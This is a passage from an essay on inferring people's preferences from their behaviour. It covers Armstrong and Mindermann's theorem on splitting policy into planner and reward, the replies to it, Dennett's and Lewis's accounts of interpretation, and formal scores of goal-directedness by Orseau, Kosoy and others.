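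The choice of programming language can outweigh these figures. Translating between two languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of the translator, which does not depend on the agent. If the translator takes 4,000 bits, another language could reverse the thermostat's 10-bit gap but not the person's larger one. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a language designed for the purpose, the single symbol 0 could stand for the intended interpretation, with every other pair extremely long. Designing such a language would require already knowing the intended interpretation. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so the result rests on an intuition that c should be small.

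### What is proved and what is argued

The theorem establishes that the degenerate interpretations are close to the minimum complexity among the pairs compatible with π, but it leaves open whether the intended one is far from that minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture separately, in Conjecture 9, that the complexity of a reasonable interpretation is not close to the minimum. Their informal summary presents both claims as a theorem, which makes the case look more complete than it is.

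They describe their support for the conjecture as mostly qualitative, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would come close to solving the whole problem. One argument is that facts about biases contain a lot of detail. Another is that judgements about rationality vary with the culture and history of whoever makes them, so a particular interpretation contains information about the interpreter as well as the person being interpreted. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. Economists have come closest with revealed preference, which assumes that people want what they choose. That is often an acceptable approximation, but it treats every failure as something the person wanted.

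The paper was submitted to the machine-learning conference NIPS 2018, which published three anonymous reviews. The conjecture drew the sharpest criticism. The submitted version derived the high complexity of the intended interpretation from a formal assumption that describing π and the bias function together takes over 5C more bits than describing π alone, where C is a constant like c. One reviewer called this a strong and unjustified assumption, and suspected that the authors had picked the number 5 to make the proof work. The same reviewer asked for an upper limit on C. Each extra bit allowed doubles the number of programs short enough to qualify, so with a large C, a great many interpretations are "among the simplest". After reading the authors' response, the reviewer was convinced by their explanation of the assumption and raised the paper's score.

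Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans, and pointed out that existing methods perform well enough in practice without recovering the true reward function. The third reviewer had no such doubts and praised the paper's quality and significance.

An experiment could not settle Conjecture 9 directly, because no algorithm can compute K. If one could, a program far shorter than a million bits could print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This is a contradiction, because a string that such a short program can print has a complexity below a million bits. Someone can still show that an object is simple by producing a short program for it, so a short program that derived a person's bias facts from her policy would refute the conjecture. However, decades of failure to find such a program would not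 prove the conjecture.

### Whether the intended interpretation could be the shortest

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such a program might exist. He called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, under which no program produces a person's policy in fewer bits than the intended interpretation does.

The simplicity theorem is consistent with this. Each degenerate interpretation contains a program for π, and the shortest such program might be the intended planner running on the intended reward function. The indifferent interpretation of Ann would then contain a complete model of her, including her desires, inside a wrapper that assigns her none. The wrapper would make it slightly longer than the intended interpretation, so a search that tried shorter programs first would find the intended interpretation before any of the degenerate ones.

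With the invented figures, the person's intended interpretation would then take 1,000,000,000 bits to describe instead of 1,000,010,000, while the degenerate one would still take 20 bits more than the policy. The prior odds would favour the intended interpretation by about a million to one, and the theorem would still be true.

Kokotajlo thought that the three arguments for Conjecture 9 did little against his hypothesis. He granted that the intended interpretation is complex, but argued that the policy is too, and that only the difference in complexity matters. The interpretation also contains more information than the policy, but every way of generating something contains more information than the thing it generates. For instance, a short verbal description of a long row of nines shows how to spell "digits", which the number itself does not, yet the description is shorter than the number.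 Researchers have long failed to find a simple method, but they have never searched by listing all programs in order of length.

He added that the same arguments, if they worked, would discredit Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by dynamical laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This equation has the same form as p(R) = π, and it also has degenerate solutions. C could be an empty void, with a single law that the events in E then happen, or C could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated and contain information that E lacks, and physicists are still searching for them after centuries. Few philosophers of science would conclude from this that simplicity cannot identify the laws of nature.

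### The exchange over bias facts

Armstrong replied by comparing interpretations to compressed files. One file unpacks to a picture and a blank page, and another to the same picture and a second, detailed picture. The shared picture represents the policy, and the detailed one represents the bias function. If both files are as small as possible and the detailed picture is at least partly independent of the shared one, the file with the detailed picture must be larger.

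Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what is in dispute. If his hypothesis is right, the pictures are not independent, because the shortest program for the policy already contains everything needed to work out the biases. Armstrong granted that a simple derivation was possible, but maintained that anyone who believes one exists should support that claim, and that the failure to find one so far counts against it.

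By this point they disagreed only about the size of K(B | π). Armstrong expects it to be large, and the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis implies that it is small. If the hypothesis is true, there is a short recipe for B: find the shortest program that outputs π, read off its planner and reward function, and calculate the regret. Nobody could carry out this recipe for a person, so nobody would have discovered the biases this way. Philosophers and economists have ruled out only the short methods they could use, so their failure to find one is about as likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. It is therefore much weaker evidence against the hypothesis than Armstrong supposes.

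A more serious weakness of the hypothesis is that it requires human behaviour to come from a planner using a reward function. One commenter would be "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise and that drove their behaviour. Kokotajlo, who also had doubts, expected a better theory of the brain to describe many components that do not automatically divide into planner and reward. People would then have to debate which components a helper should be faithful to and which it should improve upon, and he thought the debate might depend on philosophical questions that simplicity cannot settle.

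The prior could give the wrong answer even for a brain with exactly two parts. If the brain tracked pain as a positive quantity and worked to reduce it, the shortest pair might resemble the fuel-cost controller, with pain as the reward function and a planner that always minimises it. That pair would describe the mechanism correctly but imply that the person wants pain.

The commenter also offered a counting argument. If N interpretations have roughly the complexity of the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest of them is about 1/N. Kokotajlo objected that this treats the competitors as random draws. He argued that many of them are the correct theory with a needless complication added, so a search for the simplest theory would not select them. His reply works against the wrappers and double negations of the simplicity theorem, but not against interpretations that divide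 the behaviour differently and need no added complication.

Armstrong said two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate interpretations. He was more concerned that others almost as degenerate would take their place. Excluding those would take more information, and by the end someone would have specified the intended interpretation by hand.

Another commenter suggested that what a person says, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising right now", is evidence about the split itself and would rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong answered that a statement is also an act, and that the observer has to decide whether it is sincere and accurate. The policy π already includes everything Ann would say, so the indifferent planner produces any admission of laziness she would make, even if she has no preferences.

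### Physics and counterfactuals

The parallel with physics depends on what each split is for. Armstrong held that physicists want to predict events, including those in experiments they have not run. The equivalent for a person is learning her policy, which Armstrong's observer already knows. He argued that a physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power would have finished, while someone with the same advantages who wanted to help Ann would still have to choose an interpretation.

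Kokotajlo replied that physicists also answer counterfactual questions, and need the split between laws and conditions to do so. Suppose someone asks whether any missiles would have flown if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes on the internet. The usual method is to change the conditions, hold the laws fixed, and work out the consequences. If the only law is that the actual history happens, changing the conditions changes nothing. This degenerate theory of physics then implies that posting the codes would have been safe, so relying on it could be as dangerous as relying on a degenerate theory of Ann.

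One participant suggested answering such questions without any decomposition, by adding the imagined event to the record of everything observed so far and having a good predictor forecast what comes next. If that works, physics does not need the decomposition. A helper still does, because a forecast of what Ann would do with a free gym pass does not include whether she would be better off.

Another comment identified what seems to be the most important disanalogy with physics. Over the history of the universe, the same laws have acted on many different conditions. A physicist can drop a ball from one height and then from another, and a law that merely lists past events will not cover the next drop. Ann's planner takes a reward function as its input, but an observer never sees the planner run on a different one. The observer has only one policy to work from and never sees the reward function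 behind it. Physicists can apply simplicity to the results of repeated experiments, which are missing in the case of a single person's preferences, so the parallel does not show that the argument proves too much.

The razor's standing in science is also less settled than the parallel suggests. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend it against Daniel Herrmann, who claimed that algorithms favouring the most complex hypotheses can learn just as efficiently. They argue that his analysis leaves out essential parts of the theory and that no such algorithms exist. But they present razor-based algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods rather than a failed proof that simple hypotheses are true. A pragmatic defence depends on results, so it doesn't help us choose between the competing interpretations of Ann, which all predict her behaviour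 equally well.

Kokotajlo's best example for his own side is a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously, and gives to ineffective charities. An observer can explain each lapse separately or suppose that the man wants people to think he cares. Most observers find the second explanation more plausible, in large part because it is simpler. The example shows that simplicity can help an observer choose between interpretations. But both interpretations assume that the man is trying fairly competently to get what he wants. The observer has already excluded the possibility that he wants to look selfish and keeps failing, and so uses simplicity only to choose among the remaining interpretations.

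### Counting running time as well as length

Kokotajlo suspected that program length alone was the wrong measure for a finite mind. A very short program might simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, simulate our world, and write out his policy where it is easy to find. Running that program and reading off the policy could be the shortest description of what he does, but it would take an extremely long time. A speed prior avoids such cases by penalising running time as well as length.

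Armstrong and Mindermann had considered two measures of this kind. If l is the length of a program and t the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function, then for each pair one takes the smallest possible value of

Kt = l(p) + l(R) + log t, or KT = l(p) + l(R) + t.

The indifferent interpretation does well on either measure. Its planner doesn't use the reward function, so running the planner takes about as long as running the policy itself.

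The greedy interpretation seems more vulnerable. To choose an action, the greedy planner uses R_π to score every available action, and R_π runs the whole policy each time to check whether π would take that action. With 1,000 actions, it runs the policy 1,000 times. This adds only about 10 bits on the first measure, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10, but multiplies the running time by 1,000 on the second.

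If planners may read the source code of reward functions, the greedy planner can be modified to avoid nearly all of that extra running time. The modified planner checks whether the reward function has the form "1 if π takes this action, 0 otherwise". If so, it extracts π and runs it once. Otherwise, it behaves like the ordinary greedy planner. It gives the same output as the ordinary planner for every reward function, but on reward functions of this form it runs almost as fast as the policy π.

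Other repairs fail in similar ways. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent interpretation, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy one. Some people proposed that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex, which excludes both. But an observer can still meet this requirement by dividing all situations into two sets with a simple rule, then using the indifferent interpretation in one and the greedy interpretation in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann suspected that most such proposals came from a wish to escape their theorem rather than from a theory of how planners and rewards should relate.

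Kokotajlo's main objection also applies to speed priors. The degenerate interpretations remain near the minimum under these priors, but the intended interpretation could still be the minimum itself. He thought this somewhat more plausible when speed counts, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove it false.

### Dennett's thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett appears to take the opposite view of complexity in *True Believers* (1981). He argued that an interpreter has more freedom with a simple system than with a complicated one, and he also used a thermostat as his example.

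One might grant a thermostat half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires, such as for a warmer room. Yet it has no concept of heat, rooms or boilers. Connected to different equipment, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its internal states support only the claim that it can believe some quantity A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F, it should do K.

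Dennett then improves the thermostat. It can now see whether people in the room are huddled and shivering, and someone can tell it that the room is cold. If it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it knows enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping on the doors. Nobody could any longer attach it to a train and expect it to work. With each addition, fewer interpretations fit its internal states, until "a unique semantic interpretation is practically (but never in principle) dictated".

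He credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with a comparison that makes the same point. A coded message of three letters could mean almost anything, but the longer the text, the smaller the chance that two unrelated decodings both make sense. McCarthy (1979) also discussed thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, where he thought that ascribing mental qualities was most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for those whose structure is largely unknown. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a related test, which is whether a desire unifies facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal's desire for food does this, because the animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. By that standard there is little reason to ascribe desires to a simple thermostat,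 because one mechanism explains all its behavior.

Dennett's view suggests that a person should be the easiest agent to interpret. He said that radically different interpretations with equal support are "practically negligible" for human beings, although they matter in theory. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any reward function to be attributed to a person. Both claims can be true because Dennett's interpreter starts by treating the system as perfectly rational and revises downwards as circumstances require, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann place no limit on how irrational the agent may be.

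Suppose a device turns the heating on or off in each of 20 situations, and in each one it prefers one of the two. There are 2^20 possible sets of preferences. The number that fit the device's behaviour depends on how often the interpreter assumes the device can act against its preferences.

| Mistakes allowed | 20 situations | 40 situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| At most one in ten | 211 | 102,091 |
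| Any number | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

If no mistakes are allowed, only one set survives, however many situations there are. If the device may be wrong in up to a tenth of them, more sets survive in the larger device, but they are a much smaller share of the total, about 1 in 5,000 with 20 situations and 1 in 10 million with 40. Dennett describes this effect. In the bottom row, every set survives at both sizes, so complexity only increases the number of answers.

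The count treats each situation separately, so it understates how much an interpreter can learn from a complex system. One target temperature explains why the improved thermostat buys fuel, attends to the doors and responds to shivering people. Under a wrong target, all of these actions would count as mistakes. If the interpreter assumes that mistakes are uncommon, a short reward function that explains many actions is much more credible than a long one that explains each action separately.

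Dennett's objection to treating a lectern as a rational agent also applies to the greedy interpretation. A rational lectern that believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world, and wanted above all to stay there, would keep still, as real lecterns do. Dennett dismisses this interpretation because it gives no predictive power. People already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match. The reward function R_π has the same defect, since nobody can write it down without first knowing π. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does know π in full, so the intended interpretation cannot improve this observer's predictions either.

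Dennett also imagined observers in nearly that position, Martians who predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. Dennett argues that they would miss a real pattern, because the broker could have ordered his 500 shares of General Motors with countless other movements of finger and voice, and the market would have responded in the same way. This is a good reason to describe people as agents even when one can predict them without doing so. However, it does not settle the choice between (p, R) and (−p, −R). The different movements would also have the same effect if the broker dreaded owning the shares and always did what he dreaded, and only the presumption of rationality excludes such a broker.

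A reader challenged Armstrong on this case, writing that simplicity may be unable to separate two pairs of symbols, but that Armstrong had not shown it could not separate a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong answered in *preferences as an instinctive stance* that there is only one physical person. He argued that having preferences is an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, and that his purpose is to satisfy the preferences, whereas Dennett's is to predict behaviour. He accepted that Dennett's method can accommodate a good deal of irrationality, but argued that the interpretation that predicts best need not be the one a helper should act on. Armstrong is right that both descriptions apply to the same body, but his reply does not rule out that something about how the body works favours one of them.

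The disagreement narrows further in the cases Dennett leaves out. In *True Believers* he sets aside the "knotty problems" of irrationality, and concedes that his method fails even for mild and familiar lapses such as self-deception. In those cases he thinks there is no fact of the matter about exactly what the person believes and wants. He also allows that two rival interpretations may be about equally good, and better than any others. His method gives a clear answer for Ann's rested evenings, but it may give two answers for her tired evenings, when a helper would most need a clear one.

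## Rationality as a test of an interpretation

The presumption that excludes the self-defeating stockbroker is called the principle of charity in philosophy. An interpreter who follows it prefers the interpretation that makes the agent largely rational and largely right. Neil Wilson coined the phrase in 1959. Donald Davidson and David Lewis later each wrote a paper called *Radical Interpretation* about how an interpreter could use the principle to understand someone from scratch.

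### Interpreting from scratch

In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson considers an interpreter who does not know a speaker's language but can observe which sentences he accepts as true, and in what circumstances. This evidence cannot include the details of what he believes, so she has to work out his meanings and his beliefs at the same time. For example, Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. The sentence may mean that it is raining, but it may also mean that it is snowing, with Kurt wrong every time he accepts it. As with p(R) = π, she must infer two unknowns from one set of observations, and a strange answer for one can always make up for a strange answer for the other. Davidson's interpreter resolves this by assuming that Kurt is mostly right about the weather.

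Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, set a larger problem. An imaginary interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to derive his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis wanted to know which principles connect the physical facts to the mental ones, rather than to find a practical method. He listed six principles, which he thought were platitudes everyone already uses to understand people.

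Lewis's principle of charity requires the interpreter to ascribe to Karl, the person being interpreted, the beliefs and desires he ought to have. In the interpreter's opinion, those are roughly the ones she has herself, or would have had in Karl's place. Lewis refined the principle to allow for Karl's different life. The same way of learning from evidence should lead to the interpreter's beliefs given her history and to Karl's beliefs given his. The same basic values should also produce the interpreter's desires when combined with her beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs. The match need only be approximate, since upbringing may also have changed Karl's basic values, for example by teaching him to like raw eel.

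The rationalization principle requires the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis stated it in terms of decision theory. Of all the things Karl's body could do at a given moment, the one it does should have the highest expected utility according to those beliefs and desires.

The other four principles concern language. Truthfulness requires that, if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to say it only when there is a lion, and should expect others to do the same. Generativity requires meanings to follow from a finite set of rules, preferably a simple one. The manifestation principle is that what Karl is disposed to say should normally express his beliefs, unless he has a reason to deceive. The triangle principle requires his beliefs and desires to be the same whether the interpreter states them in his language or in hers.

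Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires before his language, treating his speech at first as one more kind of behaviour. The interpreter therefore relies almost entirely on the principles of charity and rationalization to establish what Karl wants. Lewis thought there should also be a manifestation principle for desires, which would let an interpreter take Karl's saying "I want to exercise" as evidence that he wants to exercise, but he did not see how to state it.

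### Why perfect rationality is too easy

If the best interpretation were the one that made the agent most rational, the greedy interpretation would always be among the best. It fully satisfies Lewis's rationalization principle, because Ann has no regret under it. The intended interpretation does worse, because under it she loses 0.4 on tired evenings. A test of rationality alone would therefore reject the interpretation that most people find reasonable and accept one that could be written even for a lectern.

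Charity therefore has to restrict what an agent can sensibly want, as well as how well she pursues it. Lewis's condition on basic values does this. An interpreter who looks for values that she and Ann could share will not arrive at the greedy reward function, because nobody finds in herself a basic desire to perform exactly the actions she performs. Dennett's intentional stance contains a similar restriction. His interpreter works out which desires the agent *ought* to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. *True Believers* starts the list with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.

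The restriction works only because the interpreter already takes her own desires to be ordinary. If she interpreted herself greedily too, she and Ann would share a basic value, doing whatever one does, and Lewis's condition would be met. The interpreter therefore needs an interpretation of herself before she can use charity to extend it to other people.

A charitable interpreter may also be unable to say that anyone is irrational. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, observed that the usual statements of the principle seem to undermine claims of irrationality that social scientists make with good reason. He proposed that charity belongs to the preparatory stage of interpretation, when a translator needs a first approximation. On that view, the brother's account of Ann, in which she never makes a mistake, would be a sensible starting point that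 a better account could replace.

Richard Grandy had suggested a different remedy in *Reference, Meaning and Belief* (1973). Under his principle of humanity, an interpreter looks for the interpretation on which the agent's beliefs and desires are related to one another and to the world in ways as similar to our own as possible. She may ascribe any error that she can imagine making. Most people know what it is like to want to exercise but be too tired to go, so they can ascribe this to Ann without making her less intelligible. An interpretation on which she hates exercise but goes whenever she feels well would make her very strange.

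This principle is the most promising for the cases that matter to a helper, because it allows for ordinary human failings. But its answer depends on who is interpreting. Ann's brother may always have gone out when he wanted to. If he applies the principle honestly, he will conclude that Ann wants to stay at home, because he has only ever stayed at home when he wanted to. Lewis anticipated the complaint that charity only reflects the interpreter's opinion, and asked whether it would be better to go by an opinion one does not hold.

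Robert Williams tried to remove some of this dependence in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He distinguished structural rationality, which is consistency among beliefs, desires and actions, from substantive rationality, which is believing and wanting what one has reason to. He held that the correct interpretation makes the agent as substantively rational as possible, given her experiences and her dispositions to act. The greedy Ann is perfectly structurally rational, but she has no reason to care about matching a list of her own actions. Because Williams's standard is what there is reason to want, Ann's brother can be mistaken about whether an interpretation meets it. However, anyone who applies the test needs a view about what is worth wanting. If Ann has good reason to exercise and good reason to rest, two people with different views will still interpret her tired evenings differently.

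Lewis expected some disagreement to be permanent. When no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. One of his examples is "the confused desires of a compulsive thief". Ann on a tired evening is a milder case. Rationalization favours her brother's interpretation, while charity about desires may favour the intended one. Lewis refused to accept that two very different interpretations could both satisfy all the principles *perfectly*. A proof that they could, he wrote, would show only that some principles were still missing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is not such a proof, because their degenerate pairs violate charity. But Ann's helper can be left without an answer even if Lewis was right, because two imperfect interpretations may be equally good compromises.

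Nine years later, Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, called his original problem "unduly individualistic" and said it would have been the right one only if Karl were a unique being. Evidence about other people helps. If thousands of tired people later pay friends to drag them out, tiredness starts to look like an obstacle for people in general. But the observer still has to assume that people mostly pursue what they want, because negating everyone's reward function and everyone's planner together would leave all of the behaviour the same.

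### Putting charity into a formula

Several researchers have expressed the principle of charity as a formula. Each formula scores a utility function higher if the agent serves it well and lower if the function looks contrived.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to apply an ethical theory, on which the best world is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, to a world made only of physics. He used cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by fixed rules. Nothing in such a grid is labelled as an agent, so he asked of every structure in it, meaning any finite pattern of cells, how probable each utility function u is as an account of what the structure wants. If str@i is the fact that the structure exists at time step i, then by Bayes' theorem

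P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i).

The term P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure there. It is high if the structure serves u well and few other structures would. Increasing entropy, a measure of disorder, is therefore a poor candidate for the goal, since entropy increases with or without the structure. The prior P(u) is how plausible the goal is in itself, and Oesterheld suggested making it smaller for functions that take longer to describe. He intended the prior specifically to exclude utility functions tailored to the structure, such as the greedy reward function.

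He did not then pick the most probable u. A structure's welfare in a history h of the world is an average over all of them:

U_str@i = Σ_u P(u | str@i) · u(h).

Suppose the only candidates for Ann's reward function are the intended one and her brother's. If each has a probability of one half, the gym and the television both average 0.4 on a tired evening, and the helper has no reason to prefer one over the other. Any change in the probabilities breaks the tie. Averaging is a sensible way to handle doubt, but the result depends on the priors, which Oesterheld described as ultimately subjective.

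### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, asked whether a system is worth describing in terms of goals at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) separates this question from inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that there is a goal and tries to infer it. Orseau and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent is a goal together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the best action towards it.

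If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the two kinds of explanation give to the observed outputs y after the inputs x, each averaged over all the devices or goals under consideration, and the observer starts out neutral, then

P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

The agent's share allows for mistakes. An agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the formula averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. When there are four possible moves and exactly one of them is best at each step, a path of T moves with T⁺ best ones gets the probability

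π_u(y | x) = (1/3)^(T − T⁺) / ((T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)),

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose which moves are the good ones. Ten perfect moves out of ten get a probability of 1 in 11. With eight out of ten, it drops to 1 in 4,455, which is still far above the roughly 1 in a million that a random walker would give to any particular path.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving round a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a different balloon. The possible devices were the about 280 trillion rules that choose a move based on the last move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

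| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

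The third row suggests that we can interpret people even when they make mistakes. The triangle wasted 30 steps, but the blue balloon was hard to reach by following any simple rule, so the best explanation is still that the triangle was heading there and made mistakes.

In the fourth row, the agent's score of 30.30 depends on the extra assumption that the triangle may change its goal along the way. Without it, the agent's score is 92.14, much worse than the device's, and the triangle no longer counts as an agent. A model that lets goals change would probably describe Ann as wanting exercise on some evenings and television on others, which is her brother's interpretation. A tendency to be distracted from one's goal and a tendency to change it produce the same path, and the modeller's assumptions determine which one the model infers.

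The greedy interpretation does not appear in these experiments because the experimenters listed the goals themselves and did not include "follow exactly this path". Orseau and colleagues met the difficulty again when they considered an unrestricted list of goals with a penalty for devices that take a long time to compute. The penalty does not count the agent's planning, so if every device can be redescribed as an agent, everything may look like one. They suggested compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. That may work, but they chose the correction to avoid unwanted answers.

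### How competence can count against a contrived goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed a score that weighs how well an agent serves a utility function against how complex the function is. Let G be the agent, G* the policy it follows, and ⌈G⌉ the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, so that U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility that would result if policy π were running inside that boundary. Let ξ be a distribution of policies to compare it with. Then

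Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_{π∈ξ}[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ].

The denominator is the chance that a policy drawn from ξ would do at least as well. If almost no policy would, the denominator is tiny and the score is high. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the score gives the rarity of the performance minus the complexity of the goal, both in bits.

In an invented example, a chess program solves 40 puzzles, each offering two moves, only one of which wins. In eight of the puzzles, the winning move gives up the queen. The comparison policies choose by tossing a coin. The observer knows the rules of chess, so stating "win" takes only 10 bits. A utility function that ranks keeping the queen above winning takes 16 bits, and one with no preferences takes 2. The greedy utility function takes 45 bits, one for each of the 40 moves the program made plus 5 for overhead.

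Under Kolmogorov complexity, the greedy function could avoid most of this penalty by containing its own chess search. In a related definition, Kosoy therefore penalizes computing time as well as length, on a scale where a brute-force search through n bits adds about as much as writing n bits down. Checking whether a game has been won needs no search, so the penalty for "win" stays small. The speed penalties that Armstrong and Mindermann examined failed because they applied to the planner and the reward function together, whereas Kosoy's applies only to the utility function.

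One chess program finds the winning move in all 40 puzzles. A second program is identical except that its engineers made it skip every line of play in which it loses its queen, to save time. It therefore misses the eight puzzles that require a queen sacrifice. Tossing a coin would match all 40 moves with probability 2^−40, so the first program scores 40 bits. It would match at least 32 about once in 11,000 attempts, so the second program scores 13.4 bits.

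| What the program supposedly wants | Cost in bits | Score, perfect program | Score, program that keeps its queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 10 | 30 | 3.4 |
| To keep its queen, then to win | 16 | −2.6 | 24 |
| To make exactly these 40 moves | 45 | −5 | −5 |
| Nothing | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| To lose | 10 | −10 | −10 |

In this example, the score excludes all three kinds of degenerate interpretation of the perfect program. It favours "win" over the greedy interpretation by 35 bits, or about 34 billion to 1. It rejects the interpretation that the program wants to lose and always fails, because every coin-tosser does at least as well at losing. It also rejects the interpretation that the program wants nothing, because all policies would then tie.

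The last column is less reassuring. The second program was built to win, and its engineers would call the missed sacrifices a fault. Yet "keep its queen, then win" still scores better by 20.6 bits, or odds of about 1.6 million to 1. The extra clause about the queen takes 6 bits to state and explains eight moves that would otherwise count as failures. A helper who trusted the score would protect the program's queen even in positions where giving it up wins the game.

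The score would, however, narrowly favor treating unsystematic mistakes as mistakes. If the program had missed eight puzzles with nothing in common, a utility function that treated those misses as deliberate would have to list them. There are about 77 million ways to choose eight puzzles out of 40, so the list takes 26.2 bits plus some overhead, and it improves the fit by only 26.6 bits. This kind of score separates mistakes from preferences by whether a short phrase can describe them. Psychologists can describe human biases in short phrases, so the score would count a man's refusal to sell shares at a loss, or a smoker's purchase of a packet every morning, as one more preference.

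The comparison with coin-tossers also fails over a long record. Suppose a program solves four puzzles in five and its misses follow no short rule. "Win" gains about 0.28 bits with each puzzle, while a utility function that contains a complete copy of the program and rewards only what the copy would do gains a full bit. If the copy takes a million bits to specify, this second function scores higher than "win" after about 1.4 million puzzles. One commenter pointed out that the formula might in this way assign a person the utility function of acting exactly like a copy of that person's brain.

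Kosoy's related definition avoids this by comparing policies according to their complexity instead of by tossing coins. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of prior beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by those standards satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

C is her combined penalty for length and computing resources, and the D_KL term penalizes beliefs ζ that depart from a standard simple prior ζ₀. If U contains a copy of π, then C(U) is about as large as C(π). The policy π then does well at the goal without being more complex than the goal, so g is close to zero. g is high only when the goal is much simpler than any policy that can achieve it.

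Kosoy conjectured that this would partly answer Armstrong. If an agent is intelligent enough relative to one utility function, any other utility function that explains it equally well should recommend nearly the same actions. She later said she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though another version might hold. Even then, it would apply only to agents with very high g. The queen-keeping program and Ann are difficult to interpret because they are moderately competent at two different things, and "keep the queen, then win" is too short for a penalty on contrived goals to rule out.

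### Inferring one value from another

The scores above are used to accept or reject a utility function as a whole. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that this leaves out what makes human values intelligible. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from things the cousin almost certainly wants, such as staying healthy, and from what scorpions do, rather than from any behaviour towards scorpions.

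De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting what people value in situations they have never faced the value generalization problem. Many researchers think it intractable because human values look like a miscellany: fast cars, free speech, the survival of the tiger. He replies that most of them are instrumental. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she does not want the flu. An observer who sees the vaccination can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and one who knows that she wants to avoid the flu, and believes vaccines work, can predict the vaccination. In his proposed formula, the value V of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

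V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ),

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)].

This version is simplified, since the full one has to ensure that o causes x and is not merely a sign of it. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks that vaccination would lower her risk from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. Vaccination is then worth −1 − (−4) = 3 to her, though it has no intrinsic value. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

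An ordinary reward function cannot record that Miriam values one thing *because* of another, and de Font-Reaulx thinks this is why researchers have overlooked this structure. An inverse-reinforcement-learning system might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would then have no basis for predicting that she will wash her hands during an outbreak. The greedy interpretation has this problem with every action, because it assigns each one a separate reward with no reason behind it.

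Ann's helper can also reason from this structure. If exercise matters to her because she wants to be healthy, and it does her as much good on tired evenings as on rested ones, then its instrumental value is the same on both. Her brother has to add that rest has a separate value for her when she is tired. That is quite possible, but he has to show that it fits what else she does for the sake of rest or health.

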